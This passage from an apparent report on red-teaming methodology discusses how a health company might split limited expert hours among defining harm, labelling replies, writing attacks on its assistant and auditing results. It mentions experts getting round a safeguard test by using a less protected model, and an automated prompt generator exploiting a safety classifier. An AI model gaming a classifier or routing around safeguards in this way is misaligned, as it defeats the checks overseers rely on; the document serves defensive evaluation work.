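People also notice problems that nobody has thought to measure. The curiosity method in the OpenAI experiment had four times the diversity score of ordinary reinforcement learning, but when Beutel and colleagues read its attacks, they found them fairly uniform. They did not need to read thousands of prompts to see this, and no adjustment to the success rate would have revealed it.

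Claims by human attackers need auditing too. 智东西 reports that outside experts claimed 11 successes in a test of Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic examined the records and found that in nine of these cases the experts had done part of the work with a less protected model, which Anthropic's definition of success did not allow. Auditors who checked only the final results would have counted all 11.

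The case for keeping people is strongest in auditing, because audits show whether the other three jobs have gone wrong. Automated judges make errors under attack often enough that a second judge cannot replace human readers, though it can flag samples for them to check. These readers need the same protections as labellers. For example, the researchers who reviewed samples from the instruction experiment read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

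### Dividing 100 hours

Suppose the health company could start again with 100 hours of physicians' and nurses' time. If reading and labelling a reply takes 90 seconds, labelling 4,000 replies would use all of it. The plan below divides the time among all four jobs. It is a starting point based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Job | Hours | How people spend them |
|---|---|---|
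| Defining harm | 15 | Label 200 pilot replies twice, discuss disagreements, and check criteria written by a model |
| Labelling | 40 | Read 800 replies that a judge model flagged and 800 spread evenly over the 50 clusters |
| Writing attacks | 15 | Try unfamiliar approaches on the repaired assistant |
| Auditing | 30 | Read 400 replies at each of three points in training |

The company should settle its definitions first. If it changes its rule on incomplete advice after labelling 1,600 replies, it may have to spend another 40 hours relabelling them. The pilot should include replies that the judge model flagged, so that the company can also use the labels to check how far it can rely on that model.

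With the better of the two judges described earlier, the 1,600 labels would find about 200 unsafe replies. Using all 4,000 labels on replies drawn evenly from the clusters would find about 70. The 800 replies from the clusters would contribute only about 14 of the 200, but they help the company find kinds of unsafe reply that the judge misses. In the small cluster about fever in babies, physicians would read 16 replies and find about eight unsafe. If the judge had flagged none of those eight, the company would know that the judge could not detect missing emergency advice.

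The attackers should work without seeing the prompt generator's output, because it might steer them towards the same ideas. Paying them for each new kind of failure, rather than for each successful prompt, would discourage them from reusing a prompt that works. If they found nothing in fifteen hours, the company could be 95% confident only that people like them need more than five hours on average to find a failure.

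Three audits of 400 replies each are a better use of 30 hours than one audit of 1,200. The larger audit would reduce the margin of error from about 4.2 to 2.4 percentage points, but it could not show when the prompt generator had started to exploit the classifier. If most flags in the first audit are false, the company should move hours from writing attacks to labelling.

The division of hours should depend on the product. A company testing for a well-defined harm, with a classifier that already works on its own model's replies, could cut the first two jobs to about 20 hours and spend the remaining hours on attacks and audits. A company whose users include skilled and determined attackers needs more time for attacks and probably an automated attacker.

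With only ten hours, the health company should not train its own classifier. It could spend two hours writing criteria for a judge model and trying them on a few dozen replies, three hours having people attack the assistant, and five hours auditing 200 replies to automated attacks. If the judge flagged replies at the same rate as the classifier in the earlier audit and was right as often, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. That is too wide to compare two similar versions of the assistant, but narrow enough to show whether a reported success rate of 60% is actually closer to 30%.
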